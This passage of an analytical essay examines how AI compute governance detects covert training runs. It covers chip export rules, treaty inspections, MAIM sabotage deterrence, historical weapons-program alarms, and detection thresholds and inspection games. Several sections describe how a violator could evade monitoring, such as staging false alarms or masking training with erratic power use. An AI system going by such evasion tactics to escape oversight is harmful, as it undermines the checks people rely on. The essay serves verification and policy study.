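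A miss carries broad legal risk. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The Bureau also says a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these arrangements, and it wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable, and WilmerHale question whether the Bureau has the legal authority for every part of the new rule. If the Bureau's reading holds, a provider that judged a customer lawful in 2024 will learn that it missed a violation, even though the customer's conduct hasn't changed.

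### What the rule has cost so far

The first costs appeared within days. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. A cloud executive complained that no one knew how to apply for the license, although the 90-day period was already running. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* reports that some lenders delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, which serves ByteDance, and that one bank declined a $372 million loan for a Malaysian site used by Alibaba. Malaysia has a lot to lose, because data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

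Most of this cost was intended, because ByteDance and Alibaba are Chinese companies and the rule was meant to affect deals that depend on them. The cost of false alarms is limited to the losses of companies that the rule wasn't aimed at. In The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*, Berkeley professor Olaf Groth warns of a ripple effect on other customers in the same data centers. A customer with no Chinese connection could lose its provider because a bank is worried about another tenant. Nvidia's reported halt could also hurt buyers that have no restricted customers.

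An alarm can harm companies before anyone knows whether it is true, as happened with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. On November 23, the United States put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist, citing a significant risk that they would divert chips to unauthorized users. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba, which owns one of the seven, says that company was listed by mistake, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. Suppliers now need licenses that American officials will normally refuse. Malaysia is advising its data centers not to serve any of the seven, The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) reports. Malaysia's trade ministry also said that one of the companies listed under Malaysia doesn't operate there and is Indonesian.

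Suppliers do miss real diversions. Servers with restricted Nvidia chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced them to its own shipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Independent Singapore reports that Gigabyte didn't know how they had reached China. Such misses may also hurt host countries, since the Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion.

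### Parties to a treaty

Under a treaty, a false alarm may lead to an inspection. The site may contain a company's unreleased models or a government's military work, and an inspector might pass these secrets to a rival. An innocent country faces this risk even if the inspection clears it. Such worries also arose in talks on a nuclear test ban, where the United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how many inspections to allow.

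A public accusation can do more damage than a private request for a visit. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information. The accused government may refuse access to avoid looking weak, and its refusal then looks like a confession. But a refusal is weak evidence of a violation if honest governments often refuse too. If 80% of violators and 50% of honest governments would refuse, a refusal multiplies the odds of a violation by only 1.6. After several false accusations, an honest government also has less reason to keep complying, because it is treated as a cheat anyway.

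A miss harms the countries that keep their promises. They go on limiting their own training while a rival doesn't, and they plan around a balance of power that no longer exists. The size of the rival's lead depends on what they missed. Many existing models exceed the draft treaty's 10^24 limit, so a single covert run just over it might not produce much of a lead. A hidden program with 100,000 chips could produce a large one. Even a small violation is worrying once discovered, because the other parties have to ask what else they have missed.

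### Answering an alarm with sabotage

Both errors become much more harmful if a government responds to an alarm with an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in early 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They expect states to sabotage a rival that is close to building superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain), because sole control of it could let that rival dominate everyone else. They argue that if every state expects sabotage, none will rush to build superintelligence. The sabotage could range from covert interference with software to missile strikes on data centers.

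Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states can't see each other's progress well enough for deterrence to be safe. In one of his examples, a false alarm, China stockpiles advanced chips for a national cloud service. The United States notices the stockpiling, wrongly concludes that China is surging ahead, and sabotages the project, and China retaliates. In another example, a miss, American intelligence fails to notice a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

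Arnold gives four reasons to expect such errors. Chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, for instance, surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress could also come too fast for intelligence services to follow, and it may be spread over many laboratories. Finally, spying can raise tensions, because the access that reveals a rival's progress can also be used to steal its work. A government that fears missing a breakthrough may therefore attack before it is sure, and its rival, knowing this, may attack even earlier.

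Even a low false alarm rate would be dangerous. Suppose two countries assess each other every month, and each assessment has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the assessments are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 70%. In the earlier example of one suspected country, if a government attacked whenever it got an alarm, more than a third of its attacks would be on a country with no covert cluster.

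Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. (Their reply appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits.) But they argue that MAIM isn't the cause, because states would have the same fears and the same incentive to attack in any race to superintelligence. MAIM is supposed to make such a race less dangerous by having states agree on inspections, discuss which activities they won't tolerate, and respond in steps that start small. Their main example of an intolerable activity is a huge number of AI systems doing AI research without people. They say most projections have this process taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

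The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already raised different objections in *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI argues that AI research becomes automated gradually, so a rival can keep advancing without ever taking a step that clearly justifies an attack. It also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat. Sabotage may also only cause delay. Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model, and Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

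Hendrycks and Khoja concede Arnold's basic point about false alarms and misses. Their reply that the danger comes from the race is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether MAIM would reduce that danger. They also expect governments to accept sabotage more readily as they grasp the stakes. If they are right, a false alarm would be more likely to lead to an attack than it is today. MAIM would have to prevent enough panicked attacks to make up for this, and neither side has tried to estimate whether it would.

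Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer to false alarms is to respond in small steps, because a government that has only slowed a rival's computers can still back down. This doesn't help with a project that nobody has noticed. They also say that MAIM works even if the victim can't tell who attacked, but they want early sabotage to serve as a warning, which requires the victim to recognize it. Large training runs often break down on their own, so a victim could mistake sabotage for a hardware fault and miss the warning, or mistake a hardware fault for sabotage and retaliate. The second mistake would be a false alarm on the other side.

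MIRI's circularity objection is only partly right. States could start with espionage and add inspections later, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, and espionage could probably find a site with 100,000 chips. It is much harder to tell whether the site is doing automated research, so the objection still applies to the activity MAIM is most concerned with. The point about delay also holds, but delay can be useful. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would still slow a determined rival and force it to spend heavily on defense.

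MIRI would rather set the limit earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centers. This would make the alarm easier to check, because inspectors can see a building full of chips more easily than they can see how automated a laboratory's research has become. MIRI accepts that an earlier limit would delay some of AI's benefits. It would also not solve the problem of small hidden sites.

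### Three alarms about secret weapons

No state is known to have attacked another's data center over an alarm about AI training. Disputes over secret weapons programs give some idea of how governments act on poor information.

In August 1998, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had found a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. Officials suspected it would hold a nuclear reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium, which would have broken a 1994 agreement. North Korea denied this and at one point demanded $300 million for a visit. In March 1999, after months of talks, it agreed to let Americans in, and the United States promised agricultural aid. The team that went in May found mostly empty tunnels that were unsuitable for either purpose. The Americans found no change on a second visit a year later.

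Settling the false alarm this way took only nine months and some aid, and the 1994 agreement survived. But the visit could resolve suspicions only about that site. American intelligence later concluded that North Korea had also been seeking equipment to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. In 2010, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

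Iraq shows the opposite response. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. UN inspectors returned that November and found no stockpiles. On March 7, 2003, the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The inspectors wanted more time, but the United States and its allies invaded on March 20. An American-led team later searched Iraq and concluded that the country had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear program in 1991. About 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

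People still argue about how much the intelligence contributed to the war, since some American officials had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein. But the intelligence contained the kinds of errors described in earlier sections. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories depended heavily on one informant, known as Curveball, who had made it up, so several reports that seemed to support each other had a common source. Many analysts also took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. If analysts don't lower their estimate of the probability of a violation after a clean inspection, inspections can't correct a false alarm. An earlier miss had made this worse, because the agencies had underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War and didn't want to do so again.

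The main error at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria, was a miss. Syria began building a reactor there in about 2001, with North Korean help. American satellites photographed the building, but its outer walls and roof hid the shape of the reactor, so analysts couldn't say what it was. The reactor was almost finished by the spring of 2007, when Israel gave the United States photographs taken inside the building.

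American officials were confident that the Syrian building was a reactor but much less confident that it was part of a weapons program, because they hadn't found a plant to extract the plutonium. President Bush decided not to bomb it. Israel destroyed it on September 6, 2007, and said nothing in public, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria cleared the site before IAEA inspectors arrived in 2008, but they found uranium particles. In 2011, the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. The miss lasted about six years, and it did limited harm only because somebody obtained the photographs before the reactor started running.

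### How far the comparison goes

The cases are most relevant to the search for large hidden facilities. In each one, outside observers suspected something but couldn't confirm it or rule it out until people got inside or obtained evidence from inside. Observers would face the same kind of problem with an unexplained building that had heavy cooling equipment.

A visit would be less conclusive for AI, however, because a data center that is running a chatbot today could have finished a forbidden training run last week. Inspectors would also find many legitimate data centers, whereas very few other buildings look like a nuclear reactor from the inside.

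AI training also leaves less time to respond. Al-Kibar took about six years to build, so Israel could find it late and still act before it produced anything. If the chips are already in place, the 390-chip violation takes only a month. The talks about Kumchang-ri alone took longer than that. Bombing is also less reliable. Israel destroyed the reactor before Syria had any plutonium from it, but an operator can copy a finished model to another country before a strike. Bombing the data center would then cause as much anger as a successful strike without removing the model.

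Al-Kibar, where Israel sabotaged a secret project and no war followed, is weak support for MAIM. So are American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to MAIM. Syria and Iran were much weaker than the countries that attacked them, whereas the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could count on the other not to retaliate. Three cases are also a small sample, and a biased one, because it would leave out secret programs that nobody ever found and false alarms that officials quietly dropped.

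### Alarm fatigue

People who keep receiving false alarms tend to respond more slowly, check less carefully, or stop responding. This is called alarm fatigue, and it can turn a detector's correct alarm into a miss. The hour-long experiment described earlier was too short to show what years of false alarms do to people.

Israel's experience in 1973 shows how false alarms can lead to a miss. That spring, its army took expensive precautions because Egypt seemed to be preparing to attack, but no attack came. Egypt also held repeated military exercises near the Suez Canal. When Egyptian troops gathered there again in the autumn, Israeli military intelligence judged that it was probably another exercise. Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6. False alarms weren't the only reason for the mistake. Israeli analysts also believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles,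 though that belief had come to look more reliable each time an alarm or exercise ended without an attack.

Some of the effect would occur even if nobody's attitude changed, because investigators have limited time. In the earlier example of 1,000 clusters with one covert run, about 22 alarms a month remain after comparison with operators' declarations. If the staff can investigate only ten, chosen at random, they have about a 45% chance of investigating the real one. Without declarations, there are about 319 alarms and the chance falls to 3%. The detector's measured detection rate is 98.9% in both cases, so a laboratory test would not reveal the problem.

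People also learn to expect false alarms. If 96% of past alarms were false, an official who assumes that the next one is false will usually be right, and may be praised for not wasting money or offending an ally. Only a real violation would expose the mistake, and violations are rare, so the habit can last for years before it leads someone to dismiss one.

A violator can also create false alarms on purpose. It could run lawful programs that look like covert training, or put large cooling units on an ordinary warehouse, and then invite inspectors in. Each fruitless visit would use up the inspectors' time and make the next accusation harder to believe. After enough of these visits, the violator could start the forbidden training run and give the same explanation as before.

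## Choosing when to raise an alarm and what to do next

Most detectors give each case a score, such as how closely a chip's readings resemble training, and somebody has to choose the score that sets off an alarm. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does, what response will follow an alarm, and how a potential violator will react.

### The curve that links the two error rates

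Suppose a detector gives innocent cases an average score of 0 and covert training an average score of 3. Both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The alarm threshold then determines both rates:

| Alarm threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 98% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 16% |

Changing the alarm threshold cannot both catch more violations and flag fewer innocent cases. Lowering it adds alarms while keeping all the existing ones, including the false ones, and raising it only removes alarms.

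The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from a threshold at which the detector never raises an alarm, where both rates are 0%, to one at which it always does, where both are 100%. Random guessing gives a straight line between these two points, and a more informative detector has a curve further above that line.

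To improve both its detection rate and its false positive rate, a monitoring body needs better evidence or a better way of using the evidence it has. The best rule for a given set of readings is to flag the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. No other rule has a higher detection rate at the same false positive rate, a result known as the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

The highest scores don't always have the highest likelihood ratios. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) give an example in which violations have a slightly higher average score than innocent cases but vary twice as much, so a very low score is also a sign of a violation. At a false positive rate of 5%, flagging only high scores would catch 37% of violations, while flagging both very high and very low scores would catch 40%.

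### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Let p be the probability of a violation after looking at all the evidence. Let C_FP be the cost of acting against an innocent party, and C_FN the cost of failing to act against a violator. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and not acting has an expected cost of pC_FN. Acting is better when:

pC_FN > (1 − p)C_FP, so p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitoring body should act whenever the probability of a violation is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%.

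C_FN, the weight given to a miss, includes only the harm that acting would have prevented. If the action is an attack on a data center, C_FN is therefore small when the operator has already copied the model elsewhere.

The same rule gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must reach. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, b/(1 − b), by the likelihood ratio, so acting is better when:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − b) / b) × (C_FP / C_FN)

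If the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio required to raise an alarm is 9,999/1,000, or about 10.

In the example with normal distributions, a score of x has a likelihood ratio of e^(3x − 4.5), which reaches 10 at a score of about 2.27. Setting the alarm threshold there gives a detection rate of 77% and a false positive rate of 1.2%. If we know only that the alarm went off, and not the score, the likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, or roughly 66. This is higher than 10 because most real violations score well above the threshold. The choice of threshold should depend on the likelihood ratio of a borderline case, here 10, because a small change in the threshold affects only borderline cases.

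An alarm from the training classifier described earlier has a likelihood ratio of about 32, so it also passes the test, even though about 99.7% of the classifier's alarms would be false at this base rate. If a false alarm is a loss of 1 unit and a miss is a loss of 1,000, acting on every alarm in a million cases would lose about 31,700 units, compared with 100,000 for never acting and 999,900 for acting against everyone.

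The rule's weakness is that someone has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. A government that considers a miss a million times worse should act on a one-in-a-million chance of covert training, and the chance at almost any large data center would be higher than that. Panda and McKeon advise designers of verification systems to avoid this kind of worst-case thinking.

### Different responses need different levels of proof

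A false alarm that leads to a letter does much less harm than one that leads to a missile strike. A single alarm threshold can't suit both. A monitoring body could instead compare each response with the next milder one and ask how much extra harm it would do or prevent. The following costs are invented:

| Response | Extra harm if innocent | Extra harm prevented if guilty | Act above | Likelihood ratio needed at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 |
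|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1 | 499 | 0.2% | 20 |
| Inspection | 50 | 450 | 10% | 1,100 |
| Sanction | 900 | 100 | 90% | 90,000 |
| Attack | 99,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 990,000 |

One alarm from the training classifier would justify a query but not an inspection. The milder responses also produce evidence that can justify stronger ones. In the staged example from earlier, a request for an explanation failed to clear 90% of violators and 10% of innocent operators, so an unsatisfactory answer has a likelihood ratio of 9. A mismatch when inspectors rerun the work has a ratio of about 19, and an inspection that finds a violation has a ratio of about 95. If the errors are independent, the probability of a violation would develop like this:

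| Evidence so far | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Classifier alarm | 0.3% |
| Unsatisfactory explanation | 2.8% |
| Mismatch when rerunning the work | 36% |
| Inspection finds a violation | 98% |

The evidence would justify an inspection after the mismatch and a sanction after the inspection. It would never justify an attack under these costs.

Taking these steps one at a time may take longer than the monitoring body has. If the query took 5 days, the rerun 7 and the inspection another 7, the process would end 19 days after the alarm. That might be fast enough for a 390-chip violation lasting a month, but 3,900 chips could finish the same run in three days. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. Daley recommends checks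 during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious work. The consequences should also be graduated, starting with measures such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

A temporary pause could allow time for the later steps. A cloud company can pause a customer's job on its own. But if the suspect owns the chips, the regulator would need legal authority, or a treaty that already required operators to pause when challenged.

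### How many inspectors to hire

The expected number of alarms is N(bd + (1 − b)f), where N is the number of cases. Suppose a body checks 10,000 clusters a month, and the operators of all of them have declared that they don't train models. If only one cluster is being used for covert training, the training classifier will raise about 307 alarms, and 306 of them will be false.

With the same assumptions about later stages, about 31 of those cases would still be unexplained after a query, and 2.4 would need an inspection. If each query took two working days, the queries alone would occupy about 31 full-time staff.

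The body should be able to handle more inspections than it expects in an average month. If cases arrive independently, a team that can handle five a month will have enough capacity in about 97% of months, but a team that can handle only two will have a growing backlog. The budget for queries is even less certain, because the classifier's false positive rate could plausibly be about 2% to 5%, which would mean 200 to 500 false alarms a month.

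If the budget is set before the threshold, it determines the threshold. In the example with normal distributions, the best threshold would produce about 117 false alarms a month from 10,000 clusters. A body that could investigate only 50 would have to raise the threshold until the false positive rate was 0.5%, which would lower the detection rate from 77% to 66%. The body could then ask its funders whether catching the extra 11% of violations was worth the cost of more staff.

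### When a violator responds to the rules

An operator's decision to cheat can depend on the chance of being caught. In the early 1960s, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of this problem using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. Researchers call the resulting models inspection games.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes a basic version. An operator that follows the rules gets nothing. One that breaks them gains G if nobody notices and loses P if inspectors catch it. With a detection rate of d, the expected gain from cheating is (1 − d)G − dP. Cheating doesn't pay if this is negative, which means:

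d > G / (G + P)

If the penalty is four times the gain, a detection rate above 20% is enough to deter violations. The simpler model used earlier gave 25% because, in that model, violators kept their gain even when caught. If the penalty is only a tenth of the gain, the detection rate must be above 91%.

False alarms weaken deterrence here too. If each one costs an honest operator K, the condition becomes d > (G + Kf)/(G + P).

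False alarms also give the inspectors a reason to stop checking. If every operator were honest, inspections would catch nobody and still cause false alarms, so the inspectors would do better to stay at home. But operators would then start to cheat. In the model's equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behavior, operators sometimes cheat. The odds of a violation are:

(C_FP / C_FN) × (f / d)

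With the training classifier's error rates, and if a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, about 1 case in 32,000 would be a violation. The base rate in this game therefore depends on how inspectors and potential violators respond to each other. Halving the false positive rate would roughly halve the number of violations, because inspectors would be more willing to keep checking.

Avenhaus shows that inspectors can do better by committing in advance. If they credibly announce that they will always check, at a threshold that gives a high enough detection rate, honest behavior becomes an equilibrium. A treaty could make this commitment credible by making inspections routine, so that inspectors couldn't skip them to save money or avoid a quarrel.

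Commitment also changes the best threshold. In the example with normal distributions, a threshold of 3.84 gives the 20% detection rate that deters an operator facing a penalty of four times its gain. The false positive rate would be about 0.006%, compared with 1.2% under the expected-cost rule. But an operator that wasn't deterred, perhaps because it doubted that anyone would impose the penalty, would escape detection 80% of the time.

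Inspectors also have to be unpredictable. Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, probably partly because regular fare dodgers recognized them and got away. An operator with a few days' notice of a visit could likewise hide a training job.

A violator can even exploit a limit on false alarms. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) considers inspectors who must keep their false positive rate below 5%. The inspected country can choose an arrangement that forces them to set the alarm threshold as high as possible, which lowers the detection rate. An AI operator might force the threshold up by running innocent work with erratic power use. If this doubled the standard deviation of innocent scores in the example, the monitoring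 body would have to raise the threshold from 2.3 to 4.7 to keep the false positive rate at 1%. The detection rate would then fall from 75% to 5%.

### Gaps in detection

Violators will usually cheat where they are least likely to be caught. In their RAND paper, Baker and colleagues allow for an exception when the easiest violation to hide is also very expensive.

The deterrence condition helps show which gaps in detection matter. In the earlier example, the detection rate was 95% at known clusters and 30% at hidden sites. If the penalty is four times the gain, both rates exceed the 20% needed for deterrence, so a violator would expect to lose at either kind of site. If the penalty only equals the gain, deterrence requires 50%, and a violation at a hidden site has an expected gain of 0.4G. Raising detection at known clusters to 99% would not change that. Finding more than half of hidden sites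 would remove the expected gain, and so would making a secret site cost more than 0.4G extra to build.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies this kind of reasoning to an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. In Gan's main example, each country values the pause at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if:

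1.0d + 3.2(1 − d) ≤ 2.5, so d ≥ 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 32%

A detection rate of 32% is enough to deter, but if a country cheated anyway, it would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. In the example, that much monitoring would cost each country more than the pause is worth. The most monitoring they would be willing to pay for would detect only about 49% of secret advances.

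Gan also finds that the problem gets worse during a pause. Computing power keeps growing, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up with its rival faster, which leaves less time to detect it. A country that cheats from the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up, but one that starts after two years would need fewer than six. The required monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving its cost would extend that limit to almost 32 months, while doubling it would make the agreement unworkable from the start.

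These results depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would make the pause less attractive to honest countries. But it shows why detection isn't enough without a credible response. In a version where a renewed race had an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leading country would rather keep waiting than restart its own program. Its threat to restart wouldn't be credible at first, so no amount of monitoring could deter a violation.

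False alarms can also stop developers from joining an agreement. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simple model to find a fine large enough to deter cheating but small enough that honest developers still want to take part. In its example, cheats have a 50% chance of being fined, honest developers have a 6% chance, and any fine between about 1.0 and 4.7 units works. With the other numbers unchanged, no fine would work if honest developers' chance of being fined rose above about 19%.

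### Three inspections or seven

Arguments over how much uncertainty to accept helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. In August 1960, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. By February 1963, the Americans had come down to seven, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three.

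The difference between three and seven inspections could matter a lot or very little. Suppose there were 30 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose which to investigate at random. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 10% chance of finding it and seven would have a 23% chance. Under the deterrence condition, three would be enough if the Soviet Union's loss from being caught was more than nine times its gain from an undetected test, and seven would be enough if the loss was more than 3.3 times the gain. If five tremors were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 43% with three inspections and 76% with seven. Seismologists could help estimate the number of unexplained tremors, but not how much the Soviet government feared being caught.

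Secrecy was the other obstacle. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that more than three inspections would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precautions against espionage while inspectors traveled to a site. In July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain then agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

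Daley uses these talks to argue that how much uncertainty a government will accept is a political choice. Technical evidence can show what instruments miss and how often they raise false alarms, but it can't determine how much risk is tolerable. Opponents of an agreement can also exploit real uncertainty. For example, exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity weakens the tremor, and critics of the test ban assumed that this would be easy to do in secret, while supporters emphasized how difficult it would be.

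Giving inspectors more access can reduce uncertainty, but it also reveals more secrets. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips it used, how the chips were connected and how busy they were. Daley notes that the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and how its leading laboratory works. Better analysis software increases this risk, because it can extract secrets from the same data it uses to detect a forbidden run.

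Daley thinks these problems reinforce each other. Fear of spying leads governments to restrict access, which leaves more uncertainty. Opponents then use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals only whether a country is complying, and to let the inspected country check what information left the site. Daley accepts that some secrets would still leak, and that nobody knows whether this approach can work against a determined government.

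Other treaties give some support to the political explanation. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, scores arms control treaties on how intensive their verification is. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons scores 56.84, while the Biological Weapons Convention scores 18.82. For the treaties that don't fit the general pattern, politics explains the score better than how dangerous the weapons are.

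### Can experts set the standard in advance?

Some of the history supports a more technical approach. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, used earthquake statistics to look for a way around the deadlock over inspections. About 73% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. Wiesner suggested accepting the Soviet limit of three inspections nationwide and adding two that could be used only in the Kurils. He judged that this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere. It might have given the Americans more assurance without exposing many more Soviet secrets, though he wasn't sure that the Soviet Union wanted a test ban.

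Better instruments also changed what negotiators needed to ask for. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that advances in seismology had made the American demand for inspections look unwarranted. Later, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the 1996 test ban treaty's verification system. Nuclear safeguards already have numerical goals, such as the 90% detection probability mentioned earlier. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

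If the standard of proof were fixed before the first alarm, operators would know what to expect, and a government couldn't lower it for a rival or raise it for an ally. Inspectors could also make the kind of advance commitment that deters violations in Avenhaus's model. Daley supports part of this approach, recommending joint tests with agreed assumptions about how someone might cheat, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty.

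Experts can measure the ROC curve and estimate how common violations are, but to set the standard, governments also have to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose two governments accept the detector from the start of this section and agree on a base rate of 1 in 10,000. One thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, so it wants the threshold that catches 77% of violations and flags 1.2% of innocent cases. The other thinks a miss is 99 times as bad, so it should raise an alarm only when the likelihood ratio reaches 101. That threshold catches 48% of violations and flags 0.12% of innocent cases. More testing could make those percentages more precise, but the governments would still have to negotiate which threshold to use.
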